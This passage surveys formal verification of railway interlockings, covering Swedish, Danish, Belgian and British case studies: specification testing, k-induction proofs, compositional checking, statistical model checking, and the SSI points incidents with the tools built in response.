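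The fault was in the interlocking itself, not in the specification or the model. Between 20 and 30 other installations had the same basic design, and Banverket had them modified too. Experienced engineers had inspected the design for years without noticing the error, although it was obvious once pointed out. Eriksson and Johansson attribute this to the difficulty of thinking of every traffic situation, even at a station as simple as Brunna.

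The choice of requirement mattered as much as the prover. Busard and colleagues assumed in their Belgian model that trains obey signals, so no train runs past the end of its route and a missing overlap never causes a collision. Under that assumption, a proof that trains cannot collide could succeed at Brunna despite the fault. The Swedish specification exposed the fault because it included signalling engineers' long-standing rule for drivers who brake too late.

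After Brunna, Banverket planned to make formal verification mandatory for a new generation of small computer interlockings, and one of its engineers verified another installation. Eriksson and Fahlén conclude that engineers quickly learn to work with an existing specification, but that writing a new one is harder.

### Ebilock: counterexamples that nobody could interpret

The second case study concerned the Ebilock 850/950, a computer interlocking made by Adtranz. A doctoral student, funded by the Danish State Railway and supervised by Logikkonsult, did the work for a yard with 22 sets of points and 33 signals. The program became a formula with about 400,000 operators, at the limit of what the prover could handle. Eriksson reports that the simplest requirements took about five minutes to check and complex ones took a day or more.

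An Ebilock program consists of standard modules, one for each signal, set of points and so on, which exchange messages. The researchers therefore tried checking a few modules at a time. This took only minutes, but most of the requirements they checked produced counterexamples, and they could not tell whether any of these could really happen. A module works correctly only if its neighbours send it correct data. To rule out impossible messages, the researchers needed a precise description of correct data, but the software's documentation wasn't detailed enough to provide one.

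The study was therefore inconclusive about the program. The model failed because it allowed messages that the missing modules might never send. Modern solvers could probably handle a formula of that size, but they could not supply the missing documentation. Eriksson concluded that designers of large systems must plan for verification from the start, so that the system divides into parts that can be analysed separately.

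Dividing the requirements along the same lines as the program also makes it much harder to see whether they are the right ones. A signalling engineer wants to know that when a signal is green, every track section in its route is clear. Eriksson shows that for a single module, this becomes a requirement about messages. If the module confirms a lock towards the start of the route, it must have received a request from the start and a confirmation from the far end, and its own track must be free.

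### What the specification left out

The specification covers what an interlocking should do when its own parts work. It includes rules for faults in trackside equipment. For example, a main signal must count as being at stop if the interlocking has lost control of it. The specification omits requirements on how the interlocking is built, such as the requirement that a broken internal component must not create a danger. It also treats signals and points as black boxes that report their own state. Eriksson and Johansson add that a proof cannot show that the builders followed the design, or that the designer was right about how the components behave.

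Later Swedish projects filled in part of this. *Formell verifiering av CST ställverk* (Larsson, Beylin and Helander, 2010) describes the method Prover Technology used for relay interlockings around Stockholm. The engineers first proved the requirements for faultless hardware, then repeated the analysis with one relay allowed to fail. They included relays whose coil can no longer carry current, but left out contacts that stick in one position, which they considered dangerous but rarer. In the projects up to then, they had not analysed two simultaneous failures. Their model also assumes that relays react fast enough that the order of near-simultaneous events doesn't matter, so the proof cannot reveal a danger that arises when two relays switch at nearly the same time but in the wrong order.

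### Testing a specification

A prover can establish that a design satisfies a formula, but not that the formula expresses what the railway needs. The bracket and the passing loop show how easily a formula can fail to express those needs, so the specification needs its own tests.

Signalling experts at Banverket inspected and approved a translation of the formulas into plain Swedish. Eriksson considers such approval crucial, and the experts are the people most likely to notice a missing rule. However, they did not approve the formulas themselves, so they could miss a misplaced bracket if the translator wrote down the intended meaning instead of the formula's actual meaning.

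Simulation runs the formulas directly. Given a track layout, the computer behaves like an interlocking that follows the rules, and an engineer can request routes and watch what happens. Eriksson and Fahlén note that, hardware safety aside, the simulator could have controlled a station if it ran on a fast enough computer with the right connections. Simulation can also reveal rules that are too strict, when a movement that should be possible never happens.

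Other checks look for contradictions. In one demonstration, Eriksson entered layout data in which points 21 connected to track 1 but track 1 did not connect back. The tool reported the broken axiom and the missing connection. Larsson and colleagues checked that every relay in their model could switch on and off. They present this as a basic functional requirement, but it also guards against empty proofs. Their safety requirements had the form "if this relay is on, then certain conditions hold", and a relay that can never switch on satisfies every such requirement.

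Another test of the specification is to prove that its rules have the consequences they should. Fredholm proved three safety theorems from it in about four hours. In Eriksson's summary of one such result, two signals leading into the same track from different directions cannot both show green. Fredholm's version applies only when the station is not running unattended, a condition the summary omits. In unattended operation, the specification exempts certain main routes from the usual check for conflicts. Presumably the signalling on the line between stations then keeps opposing trains apart, but the theorem does not cover that protection.

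Engineers can also plant a fault and see whether the proof fails. In a correct design for the passing loop, signal 21 can send a train to track 2 only if signal 22, at the other end, has no locked route or has one locked to track 1. Eriksson reversed the first condition, so that a locked route from signal 22 counted as permission. The proof failed, and the tool helped trace the reason. Signal 21 was green although neither of its routes was ready. The route to track 1 was not locked, and the route to track 2 conflicted with a locked route from signal 22. Eriksson used this example to show how the tool explains failures, but it also tests the specification, because a successful proof would have meant that some rule was wrong or missing. This approach is limited because people plant only the faults they can think of, and at Brunna the hard part was thinking of the situation.

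Real proofs also serve as tests, because they seldom succeed completely at the first attempt. A failure can mean that the design, the model or the requirement is wrong. Larsson and colleagues describe correcting faulty models and requirements, then running the proof again. This is reasonable, but it creates a temptation to weaken a requirement until the proof succeeds. When they couldn't explain a counterexample, they asked experienced designers, who could usually judge whether the deviation was dangerous.

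### What "complete" can mean

In one sense, a specification is complete if it covers every situation. Eriksson and Johansson claim this for theirs. Once the layout is filled in, the rules determine exactly which outputs are permitted for each input, given the situation a moment earlier. Banverket's existing rules were not complete in this sense. While writing the specification, the team found flaws and unclear passages in them, and somebody had to decide what the rules should be before the work could continue. The specification was therefore partly new regulation, which was possible because Banverket had the authority to settle each question.

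Such gaps caused a problem in a later contract. Banverket had written the functional specifications for its new computer interlockings in plain language, and people considered them high quality. Normally, the supplier and Banverket would have settled the meaning of any unclear passage between them. But new European procedures required an independent assessor, who felt unable to judge the result independently after helping to decide what the requirements meant. Eriksson and Fahlén report that all parties agreed to rewrite the specifications formally.

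"Complete" could also mean that a specification covers every danger. No proof can establish this, because the formulas don't include the dangers that were missed. Eriksson wrote only that the specification was "essentially complete", and left out features that matter mainly at larger yards. Three years later, Eriksson and Fahlén described the same specification as deliberately limited in scope, a trial before any work on a more complete one.

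Even a full list of dangers would leave out what the interlocking is for. Eriksson calls it a challenge to state "positive" requirements, under which something good must eventually happen, such as a signal turning green for a waiting train. These are less clear-cut than safety requirements and can be harder to prove, because the good outcome may take many steps.

Some rules also exist only in engineers' habits. The tables that Larsson and colleagues used as a source of requirements in Stockholm did not state that some requirements applied only at the moment a relay switched, and others only after a delay. Read literally, the tables would have imposed requirements that nobody intended. Such habits vary between railways. When the Stockholm Metro licensed a formal library of general Swedish interlocking principles, the supplier adapted it to the metro's needs (Prover Technology, *Stockholm Metro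 Licenses Prover iLock for Interlocking System Configuration and Requirement Generation*, 2014).

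## Danish interlockings: verifying layouts too large for exhaustive search

Eisner's tool sometimes ran out of memory while computing which states Heerhugowaard could reach. For another decade it remained unclear how large an interlocking a model checker could handle, because researchers published few figures on size. In *Model Checking Interlocking Control Tables*, Ferrari, Magnani and colleagues (2011) set out to measure the limit and found that general-purpose model checkers can handle small interlockings but not those of medium or large yards.

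### Where general-purpose model checkers stop

A *control table* lists the conditions under which an interlocking may switch on each of its outputs. A computer interlocking runs the table as a list of Boolean equations, much like the Dutch programs. Grasso, a co-author of the study, describes the experiments in a thesis. The researchers used a generator to fill the tables with random conditions, rather than taking tables from real stations, so that they could vary the number of equations and inputs.

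The researchers gave each table to two model checkers. NuSMV stores sets of states as compact diagrams, while SPIN visits the states one at a time. A typical property was that if one output is off, another is off in the next cycle. They built the tables so that the properties were true, because a tool must cover every reachable state to confirm a true property. They generated at least three tables of each size and counted the size as too large if any of them exhausted the computer's 4 GB of memory or ran for 36 hours.

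| Tool | Mix of equations and inputs | Approximate limit |
|---|---|---|
| NuSMV | one input for every 5 or 10 equations | 70 equations |
| NuSMV | one input for every 2 equations | 60–65 equations |
| SPIN, standard settings | | 80 equations and 20 inputs |
| SPIN, with compressed storage | | 100 equations and 60 inputs |

A medium-sized interlocking has several hundred equations. Real interlockings may be somewhat easier to check than these tables, whose equations all depended strongly on one another. In a real yard, distant areas often have little influence on each other, so engineers can check them separately. Even so, for one large real interlocking, Grasso expected that only the smallest separable part could be checked. That part had four signals, seven track sections and one set of points.

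Belgian stations gave similar results. At Namêche, Busard and colleagues' algorithms for their seven harder properties cut the checking time from about 100 hours to 10. *Verification of railway interlocking* (Limbrée, Cappart and colleagues, 2016) reports that NuSMV produced no result within a day for Braine l'Alleud, which has 32 routes. When requests were allowed for only 16 of those routes, NuSMV took six days to build the set of reachable states.

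Yet the program for Heerhugowaard had 2,000 lines, and HeerHugo proved properties of it in seconds. The obstacle is therefore the search through reachable states, not the program's length. Grasso had left out the SAT-based alternative, *bounded model checking*, which looks for a violation within a fixed number of steps. In its basic form, it finds faults but normally cannot prove there are none.

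### Releasing a route behind the train

In *Formal Modelling and Verification of Interlocking Systems Featuring Sequential Release*, Vu, Haxthausen and Peleska (2017) closed this gap by combining bounded model checking with induction. They worked on the new interlockings of Denmark's national resignalling programme. The new lines have trackside marker boards instead of signal lamps. The interlocking's permission to pass a board reaches a computer on the train by radio, and the computer applies the brakes if the train goes further than permitted. The assumption that trains obey signals is therefore better supported here than on lines where it depends on the driver alone.

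Like the Belgian interlockings, the Danish ones free a route in stages behind the train, which is called *sequential release*. They may therefore grant a route while a train is still using a conflicting one, if they have already released the sections the two routes share. This means a proof cannot assume that conflicting routes are never in use at once, as it could if routes were freed only as a whole. Safety depends on the state of each section, so the model must record that state.

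Vu and colleagues add two variables for every section. One shows whether the section is free, locked for a route or in use by a train. The other shows whether the interlocking has released the section before it. Together they have six possible combinations of values. The largest Danish model has 149 sections, so these variables alone multiply the number of possible states by $6^{149}$, or about $10^{116}$.

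The model has no clock. When several events are possible, the interlocking acts first, then the points and signals respond, and then trains move. This order is reasonable because a control cycle takes about a tenth of a second, points take a few seconds to move, and a train may take minutes to pass a section. However, the proof cannot reveal a danger that arises when a train moves before the equipment has finished responding. Route requests are exempt from this order and can arrive at any moment and in any combination, so the proof covers the real ones as well as many that no timetable would produce.

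### Collisions and derailments as formulas

Instead of representing trains as separate objects, the model stores three yes/no marks for each section and direction of travel: *head*, *tail* and *occupied*. If a long train has its head in one section and its tail two sections back, the section in between has only the *occupied* mark on. The marks can represent any number of trains of any length, so nobody has to decide how many trains the proof should cover.

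Three kinds of hazard can then be written as formulas:

- A head-on collision occurs when a section is occupied in both directions.
- A rear-end collision occurs when a train enters a section that already holds another train going the same way. An arriving head flips both the head mark and the occupied mark. In an empty section, both come on. If a train is already there, the occupied mark goes off, so a head or tail in a section without an occupied mark reveals a second train.
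- A derailment occurs when a train is on points that lie the wrong way for its direction of travel, or when it enters from the single-track end while the points are still moving.

The safety property is that no section is ever in any of these situations. It is deliberately strict and counts two trains in one section as a collision even if there is room for both. British researchers considered proving the absence of collisions almost hopeless, but the Danish researchers could do it because they left out shunting and assumed that the onboard computer enforces the signals.

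### k-induction on a three-section line

A one-way line with three sections is enough to show how the proof works. A signal before each section lets a train in only if the section is vacant. The property $\varphi$ is that every section with a head or tail mark also has an occupied mark, so that no train runs into the back of another.

A proof by *k-induction* has two parts. The *base case* checks that $\varphi$ holds in the first $k$ states of every run from the starting state. The *step case* looks at any $k+1$ consecutive states, whether or not the line can reach them. If $\varphi$ holds in the first $k$, it must also hold in the last:

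$$\text{path}(s_1,\dots,s_{k+1}) \land \varphi(s_1) \land \dots \land \varphi(s_k) \to \varphi(s_{k+1})$$

Here a "path" is a sequence of states in which each state follows from the one before by a permitted step and no state occurs twice. If states could repeat, the solver could construct a path of any length that loops among unreachable states before reaching a bad one.

With $k = 1$, the base case is easy, because the line starts empty and an empty line satisfies $\varphi$. The step case fails, and the solver returns this counterexample:

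| | Section 1 | Section 2 | Section 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | tail, occupied | empty | empty |
| State 2 | empty | tail | empty |

State 1 contains a train with a tail but no head. When the tail moves into section 2, the model turns on the tail mark there but leaves the occupied mark alone, because the head should have turned it on earlier. Section 2 now has a tail mark without an occupied mark, which counts as a collision. But trains always enter the line head first, so the line can never reach state 1 and the counterexample is *spurious* (a false alarm).

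One remedy is to increase $k$, but $k = 2$ is not enough here, because the solver can still find a good state that leads to state 1. In that state, section 1 is occupied but contains neither head nor tail, as if the tail were still outside the line, and the tail then enters. For a larger $k$, the solver can place a second train in section 3 that leaves first, which adds more good states before the bad one. A large network allows many such irrelevant movements. Vu and colleagues tried increasing $k$ and found that verification soon took too long, even for small networks.

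The other remedy is to add an invariant, here *train integrity*, which requires that a section is occupied without a head exactly when the next section is occupied without a tail. State 1 violates it, because section 1 is occupied without a head while section 2 is empty.

With this invariant, $k = 1$ is enough for the small line. A tail leaves a section only if that section has no head, so the invariant guarantees that the next section is already occupied. A head moves only into a vacant section, where the head and occupied marks are set in the same step. The remaining steps, at the two ends of the line, cannot leave a head or tail without an occupied mark either. Every step also preserves train integrity, which completes the proof.

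The solver proves the extra invariant together with the safety property, so a wrong guess makes the proof fail and cannot make a false result look true. An extra invariant is therefore much safer than an environment assumption, which the solver accepts without proof. But someone has to think of the invariant, which is easy for train integrity because everyone knows that a train has two ends. The internal numbers of a neural network rarely have such a clear meaning, so it is harder to guess which invariants would help a proof.

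### A whole railway line in five and a half hours

Vu and colleagues verified ten layouts, all with $k = 1$ and extra invariants. The largest was the 55-kilometre line from Roskilde to Næstved, which has eight stations and was the first regional line in the resignalling programme. They also ran nuXmv, a successor of NuSMV with several newer methods, on the same models and invariants. The table compares their tool with the most successful of those methods, a SAT-based form of induction. All four layouts in the table are real except Lyngby, which is invented.

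| Layout | Points | Routes | Possible states | Danish tool | nuXmv, SAT-based induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyngby | 6 | 24 | $10^{79}$ | 243 s, 0.9 GB | 15 s, 0.5 GB |
| Gadstrup–Havdrup | 5 | 33 | $10^{113}$ | 230 s, 1.2 GB | 13 s, 1.0 GB |
| Køge | 23 | 73 | $10^{332}$ | 5,415 s, 8.4 GB | 148 s, 15.1 GB |
| Whole line | 39 | 179 | $10^{651}$ | 19,678 s, 23.4 GB | over the 54 GB limit |

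The number of possible states is a poor predictor of how hard a layout is to verify. Gadstrup–Havdrup has $10^{34}$ times as many states as Lyngby but took slightly less time. The whole line has roughly the square of Køge's number of states but took less than four times as long. The work depends more on the size of the formula, because induction does not list states. On Køge, nuXmv was much faster than the Danish tool but used almost twice the memory. The researchers estimated that nuXmv would need at least 90 GB for the whole line, so it might have finished on a larger computer.

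Searching the reachable states went far worse. The method based on diagrams exceeded the 24-hour limit on a layout with two sets of points and eight routes, with or without the extra invariants. Another method, IC3, searches for helpful invariants automatically. On a layout with 12 routes, it took 1,260 seconds when it had to find them all, but only 10 seconds when it was given the invariants the researchers had drawn from their knowledge of trains. Without those invariants, it could not finish Lyngby within a day.

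Vu and colleagues also planted errors in the models. When they removed a check on points that protect a route from the side, the tool found a run in which points move while in use. It found most counterexamples quickly.

These proofs cover less of the real system than the Dutch ones. Groote and colleagues translated the equations that the station's computer ran, whereas the Danish models combine a site's layout and route table with the researchers' own general description of how such interlockings behave. Checking these models would reveal an error in the route table but might miss one in the manufacturer's software. The researchers intended to cover the hardware and software with separate tests.

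### Keeping only the relevant part

Another way to handle a large layout is to remove whatever cannot affect the property. The engineer starts with the variables in the property, adds every variable that their equations use, and repeats this until nothing new appears. These variables are the property's *cone of influence*. A proof about the smaller model is therefore valid for the whole interlocking, whereas a proof with distant inputs fixed, as in Eisner's work, was not.

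James and Roggenbach, in *Automatically Verifying Railway Interlockings using SAT-based Model Checking*, apply a reduction of this kind, called *slicing*, to two real interlockings. How much it helps depends on the yard, because almost everything may be relevant if a chain of equations links one end to the other. On the Danish models, a method that combined diagrams with the cone of influence stopped at the same eight-route layout as the plain diagram method.

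### Splitting a station in two

*Compositional verification* cuts the layout into parts and proves each part separately. Limbrée and colleagues cut the Braine l'Alleud layout through the platforms into two nearly symmetrical halves with 16 routes each. The danger is that each half could send a train to the same platform, where the trains would meet head-on.

The real interlocking prevents this with two directional locks per platform, which can be called $A$ and $B$. The left half sets $A$ when it sends a train to the platform, and the right half sets $B$. The researchers wrote a *contract* for each half, a statement of what it guarantees to the other. The proof needs three results:

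1. In the left half, whenever the signal for a route to the platform is green, $A$ is set and $B$ is free.
2. In the right half, whenever the signal for a route to the platform is green, $B$ is set and $A$ is free.
3. If both contracts hold, the two signals are never green together. Otherwise $A$ would have to be set and free at once.

Only the small third proof concerns the whole station. For four such pairs of contracts, all three steps took less than 28 seconds in total, compared with 1,242 seconds for the same contracts on the unsplit model. Checking about 200 further properties inside each half took 123 seconds for one half and 424 for the other. Progress also came from a newer form of IC3, which checked ten properties of the unsplit station in 80 seconds.

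The contracts assume nothing about the other half, so each half must satisfy its contract whatever inputs it receives from the other. If the proof for the left half had relied on how the right half behaves, someone would have had to prove that behaviour too, without relying on the left half. In the Swedish Ebilock study, the researchers also checked parts separately, but nobody had documented which messages the parts could send each other. The Belgian researchers chose a cut with few connecting variables, each with a known purpose.

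### What a cut must preserve

The Belgian argument deals with particular routes at one station. *Compositional Verification of Railway Interlocking Systems* (Haxthausen and Fantechi, 2023) gives a general proof that, with its method, a network is safe if its fragments are safe.

The argument for such a result is by contradiction. Suppose a run of the whole network ends in a collision. The collision happens in a section that belongs to one of the fragments. If that fragment's own model allows everything that happens in the fragment during the run, then the model contains the same collision, and its safety proof would have failed. So whoever cuts the network must show that each fragment's model allows everything the rest of the network could do to that fragment at the cut.

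Vu and colleagues had already built some of this freedom into the edges of their models. A train leaving the modelled area ignores the next signal, which belongs to the neighbouring interlocking. Modelled trains can therefore do more than real ones, which may cause false alarms but cannot make the check miss a danger. Routes that cross the cut are harder to handle because the interlocking may need information about sections on the far side before it grants them. If the fragment's model omitted or misstated that condition, the proof could fail or mislead. Haxthausen and Fantechi therefore give each fragment a simplified version of the relevant information from the whole network.

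Macedo and colleagues looked for places to cut the network between stations where the track has a suitable shape, and called these *border cuts*. *Decomposing the Verification of Interlocking Systems* (Haxthausen, Fantechi and Gori, 2023) describes how to repeat the cutting until only small pieces remain. Under certain conditions, all the pieces belong to a library of elementary networks that the researchers have already verified. A new station then needs no model checking, only a valid division into these networks. *Automated Compositional Verification of Interlocking Systems* (Haxthausen, Fantechi and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to automate the division for networks with hundreds of elements.

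The method suits railways because the lines between stations are natural places to divide the network, and a collision always has a location. There is no obvious place to start dividing a system whose parts all influence each other or whose failures have no particular location.

### Sampling instead of proving

Some of the same Belgian researchers, working with colleagues in France, gave up exhaustive proof to handle Braine l'Alleud as a whole. They used *statistical model checking*, which simulates many random runs and estimates how often a property holds. In *Verification of interlocking systems using statistical model checking*, each run covers a busy day with 1,440 train movements, in which trains arrive, request routes and move at random intervals. Simulating and checking a run takes about 15 seconds.

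The researchers planted six kinds of error in the site data and simulated 100 days for each, and every error showed up. A missing condition in a route request caused points to move under a train on all 100 days, and a missing condition for releasing part of a route caused a collision on 93. The simulation also tested whether routes could always be set again and whether locked components eventually became free. An unnecessary condition caused no danger but blocked traffic every day. The Danish proofs would not reveal such a fault because they cover only safety.

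If no violation appears, the result is a statement about probability. To estimate the chance that a day passes without a violation to within $\varepsilon$, with a probability of at most $\delta$ of being further off, the number of runs must satisfy

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, this gives 26,492 runs, or about five days of computing. A margin of one percentage point is very wide for a railway, because it allows an accident every hundred days. Making it ten times narrower takes a hundred times as many runs, although many computers can share the work. If all 26,492 simulated days are free of violations, a sharper calculation shows with 99% confidence that violations occur on fewer than about one day in 5,750, or one day in 16 years. That bound is for a single station, and the same bound at each of the hundreds of stations in a national network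 would allow many violations a year.

The confidence also applies only to the simulated traffic. Sensors and trains in the simulation never fail, and an unusual sequence of requests may be much rarer there than in a real emergency. The researchers tried a technique called *importance splitting* to find rare events sooner. It saves runs that have come close to a collision, for example because two conflicting routes are set, and starts new runs from those points. Their test used an error that caused collisions on about 94% of days, so it provides little evidence of how well the technique finds rare collisions.

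A k-induction proof, by contrast, does not depend on how likely an event is. It covers every sequence of requests that the model permits, even one that would occur once in a million years. Neither method covers events that the model leaves out.

### Industrial use by 2026

In their 2026 history, ter Beek and colleagues report that commercial tools, such as those of Prover Technology and the French company Systerel, have adopted the combination of SAT solving and induction. Alstom has used Systerel's tool to verify interlockings on several metro lines, including in Amsterdam and Guadalajara. Since 2023, the tool has also been used on ARGOS, a French programme for a new generation of main-line interlockings from Hitachi and Thales, which was still going on in 2026.

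Formal verification of large interlockings has thus become routine for some companies, but the limits of their tools are harder to judge than those of the academic tools. The history lists the projects without layout sizes, running times or memory use, so they can't be compared with the Danish benchmarks.

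## British Solid State Interlocking: checking site data after unsafe incidents with points

The Danish proofs checked a model of how an interlocking should behave, so they could miss a mistake in the data that a real station runs on. In Britain, by May 2013, such mistakes had let points at four places move when the interlocking should have held them still for a train, even though engineers had checked and tested the site data. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, responded by demanding automatic checks, and two quite different tools came into use.

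### How site data moves a set of points

British Rail and two signalling companies developed Solid State Interlocking (SSI) in the 1980s. Newer products from both companies still use its data language. Minkowitz, in *Rule-Directed Safety Validation of SSI-Based Interlocking Application Data Models*, gives an example of a route request rule from one of these products, Alstom's Smartlock. In English, the rule is roughly: if route 5 is available, and points 2 are already at normal or free to move there, then set route 5 and command points 2 to normal.

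A separate file defines "free to move" by listing the conditions for moving each set of points to normal and to reverse. These conditions refer to track sections and to *sub-routes*, each of which is the part of a route that crosses one track section in one direction. For instance, before the points can move to normal, every sub-route that needs them at reverse must be free.

This arrangement can go wrong because the language allows the free-to-move condition to be incomplete, or a rule to command the points without testing the condition.

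Several people look for such mistakes before a British interlocking enters service. In the usual sequence, which Iliasov and Taylor (2019) show in *Automated formal verification of railway signalling interlockings*, one engineer writes the control tables and another checks them. A third writes the data from the tables and a fourth checks it. A tester and a final "due diligence" checker follow, and any of the checkers can send the work back. Busard and colleagues report that in Belgium the expert who wrote the data also ran the tests, so the process there was less independent.

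Testers run the data against a simulated railway. *Verification of solid state interlocking programs*, by James, Lawrence and colleagues, describes this as expensive, interactive work that can take any number of rounds.

### Stockley Junction, 21 May 2013

Network Rail's *Stockley Junction* (2014) is the official record of one such failure. At 02:38, a route from signal SN308 was locked and the signal was showing a proceed aspect. The signaller then requested a conflicting route from signal SN310. The interlocking correctly did not set the second route, but it still moved points 8207 to reverse for that route, when the first route should have locked them at normal.

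Signal SN308 returned to red as soon as the interlocking lost confirmation that the points were in the normal position. That protects a train only if it can still stop in time. Network Rail judged the risk to be very high because trains on this line are fast and frequent.

Points 8207 lay on a boundary between two interlockings. The incident happened because the data commanded both ends of the points to reverse before testing whether one of those ends was free to move.

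A designer introduced the mistake after an independent checker had first examined the data, while restructuring it to improve processing. Because the designer had been doing trial runs during that first check, many changes came after it, and later checks missed the error. The testers did not notice a gap in the standard specification they followed, which did not require them to set two routes in the same direction if the routes crossed or had a common destination.

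That specification came from relay interlockings. Network Rail now says that using it as the basis for testing most computer interlockings is "fundamentally flawed". This is presumably because every command to a set of points in a relay installation passes through the same locking circuit, so a few tests exercise the lock for all routes, whereas each route request in SSI data has its own check, and any of these checks may be missing.

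### Earlier incidents and what they had in common

Four months before Stockley, Network Rail's *SSI Data Assurance* (2013) had described similar failures at three other places:

- At Shenfield in April 2008, a train was standing at a platform with a green signal. After a second train had arrived at platform 2, the signaller set a new route from the same entry signal into platform 1, which moved points that the first train's route should have locked. The driver closed the doors, looked up and saw a red signal and points lying for a different line.
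- At Southampton, the signaller turned the key for one set of points, and a second set moved although a route was set over it. Testers had tried the points with the route up to a signal set, and then with the route beyond it set, but never with both.
- At Glasgow, the cause was a *swinging overlap*. Where the overlap, the safety margin beyond a signal, contains points, the interlocking can sometimes swing it from one branch to the other to make room for another train. In this case, the swing moved points that belonged to a different route.

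The briefing's lesson from the incidents at Shenfield and Southampton was that every route request must be linked to the corresponding free-to-move condition. The lesson came too late for Stockley, where the faulty data had been installed at Christmas 2012.

*Driving Efficiency & Resilience to Human Error* (Taylor, Iliasov and colleagues, 2019) suggests a deeper reason for such failures. In a mechanical signal box, the signaller moved the points and the interlocking could only stop the lever. A modern interlocking both moves the points and decides whether the movement is safe. When both functions use the same data, one mistake in that data can cause an unsafe movement and also prevent the interlocking from stopping it.

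Minkowitz attributes all the reported incidents to wrong free-to-move conditions, but the official records include other causes. At Milton Keynes in December 2008, a driver saw a signal turn green while another train was still visible on the line ahead. The signal's data did not include a check on whether the relevant track sections were occupied. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch traces the omission to a change in the messages between two interlockings (RAIB (2010)). The designer of one interlocking had made the change, and the designer of the other did not fully understand its consequences.

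The errors at Milton Keynes and Stockley nevertheless each involved a boundary between interlockings, and each was introduced by a late alteration. RAIB criticised the railway's own investigation for not covering when a change to the data should trigger a repeat of earlier checks. Repeating weeks of manual work after every edit is impractical, so somebody has to judge how much to repeat. RAIB also pointed out that the investigation had not covered automatic tools.

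### Network Rail's demand and Alstom's tool

According to Minkowitz, the incidents caused so much concern that railway authorities were starting to turn away from SSI products. Network Rail required its data suppliers to use automatic tools, above all to check free-to-move conditions. This rule appears in a module of Network Rail's *Signalling Design Handbook* (2018). Iliasov and Taylor quote a clause requiring the tools to be able to establish that points cannot be called to move when an occupied track section should be locking them.

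After Stockley, part of the response by the organisation responsible for the data was to add automated "rogue point" tests that could detect errors at boundaries. However, an earlier rogue point test had missed the Shenfield error. Passing a set of test cases is not enough to prove that something cannot happen.

Alstom therefore wrote a tool that looks for a path to an unsafe state. An independent engineer first describes the unsafe states for each set of points. For example, points 201 at Old Dalby are in an unsafe state if they were not at normal before but are now, while either of two named sub-routes is locked.

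The tool works backwards from the commands that could cause this and discards data that seems irrelevant. It then runs the remaining data forwards from a suitable starting state. Whenever the data tests an incoming message, the tool follows both possible outcomes, because the message's contents are unknown. It stops when it reaches an unsafe state or runs out of new states to explore.

This is a search through reachable states, but a much smaller one than a general-purpose model checker would attempt. The tool can check every set of points in an area of medium complexity in a few minutes, but it takes several days to check a single set that allows several movements across interlocking boundaries. State explosion is therefore worst at the boundaries, which is where the Stockley error was. Splitting the conditions into separate proofs reduces the time significantly.

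The result also depends on the rules for discarding data. Some identify certain track sections by the names engineers give them, so the tool could presumably misidentify a section with an unusual name. Others rely on separate checks of the start-up procedure and the release of routes.

The tool found known errors of the relevant kinds, including points commanded without a test and incomplete tests across boundaries. Network Rail therefore kept Alstom as an approved supplier and later paid the company to check existing installations. When Minkowitz wrote, the tool had been used in practice only to check the movement of points and the related release of locks.

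### One small proof for each rule and each step

A way to avoid searching had existed since the 1990s. In *Safety Assurance in Interlocking Design*, an Edinburgh doctoral thesis, Morley (1996) translated SSI data into a mathematical model. The full model was too detailed for most proofs, but while analysing why the data was safe, Morley noticed that an inductive invariant was enough to prove safety, so a prover could check each piece of the data separately. Morley automated this argument in a prototype built on a theorem prover.

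The thesis also examined how neighbouring interlockings communicate when a route crosses the boundary between them. It found moderately serious flaws in the design and a simple change that provably removed them.

SafeCap, a tool developed by Newcastle University and signalling engineers, applies the step-by-step argument to commercial projects. It starts from the same two documents that signalling engineers use, the track plan and the site data.

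1. An engineer enters the plan in an editor, often by redrawing it, because most British plans exist only as PDF images or drawing files. The software derives the connections between track sections, sub-routes and routes.
2. The software runs the site data with symbols in place of actual values. At each "if", it follows both branches. Each complete path becomes a *state transition*, which consists of the conditions for taking the path and the changes it makes. The language has no loops, so the list is finite. For one interlocking with 174 routes, the route requests alone gave 7,774 transitions.
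3. A signalling engineer writes each signalling principle in ordinary English and then in a restricted English with fixed sentence patterns. Somebody translates this by hand into a formula, which serves as an inductive invariant.
4. The software pairs every invariant with every transition. For each pair, a prover tries to show that the transition preserves the invariant.
5. If a proof fails, the report shows the relevant lines of data and part of the track plan.

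One of the principles that Taylor and colleagues print is that whenever a set of points is commanded to normal, every sub-route over the points in the reverse position is free. In slightly simplified notation, the formula for points $p$ is

$$c_{\text{new}}(p) \neq c_{\text{old}}(p) \land c_{\text{new}}(p) = \text{normal} \;\to\; \text{Rev}(p) \cap \text{Locked} = \varnothing$$

Here $c_{\text{old}}$ and $c_{\text{new}}$ are the commanded positions before and after the step, $\text{Rev}(p)$ is the set of sub-routes that need the points at reverse, and $\text{Locked}$ is the set of all locked sub-routes. The right-hand side means that no locked sub-route needs the points at reverse.

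Alstom's rule for route 5 shows how the proof works. The rule has three paths:

- If the route is available and points 2 are already at normal, the command changes nothing. The left-hand side of the formula is false, so the formula is true.
- If the route is available and the points are at reverse but free to move, the command changes their position. The free-to-move condition guarantees that no sub-route in $\text{Rev}(p)$ is locked, so the formula is true.
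- In every other case, the rule does nothing and the formula is true.

If the designer forgets to test whether the points are free to move, there is a path on which the route is available, the points are at reverse, and the rule commands them to normal. Nothing on this path guarantees that the sub-routes are free, so the proof fails. This is close to what happened at Stockley. The testers would have had to think of the right pair of routes to find that fault, but the prover can find it without being told which other route is locked.

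Checking a single step from any state can cause false alarms, as in the Danish proofs. SafeCap deals with them by adding invariants rather than by using k-induction over longer runs. In an example from Iliasov and Taylor, the rule that an occupied track section locks its points produced false alarms when checked alone. They disappeared once the prover could also assume that points always agree with the locked sub-overlaps (the corresponding parts of overlaps), but that assumption then needs its own proof.

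### 609,290 proofs in 37 seconds

Iliasov and colleagues give figures for three commercial projects, which they call X, Y and Z. They checked each project against 55 invariants on a 16-core computer. The number of small proofs in the table is the number of transitions multiplied by 55. The last column gives an upper limit on one type of false alarm, explained below.

| Project | Routes | Sets of points | Transitions | Small proofs | Time | Peak memory | False alarms, at most |
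|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 140 | 48 | 11,078 | 609,290 | 37 s | 42 GB | 60 |
| Y | 64 | 29 | 4,462 | 245,410 | 3 s | 4 GB | 24 |
| Z | 190 | 64 | 112,560 | 6,190,800 | 265 s | 67 GB | 619 |

For project X, the prover completed about 16,500 proofs a second. No computer could instead visit every potentially reachable state, because there are roughly $2^{2000}$ of them, a number with 603 digits.

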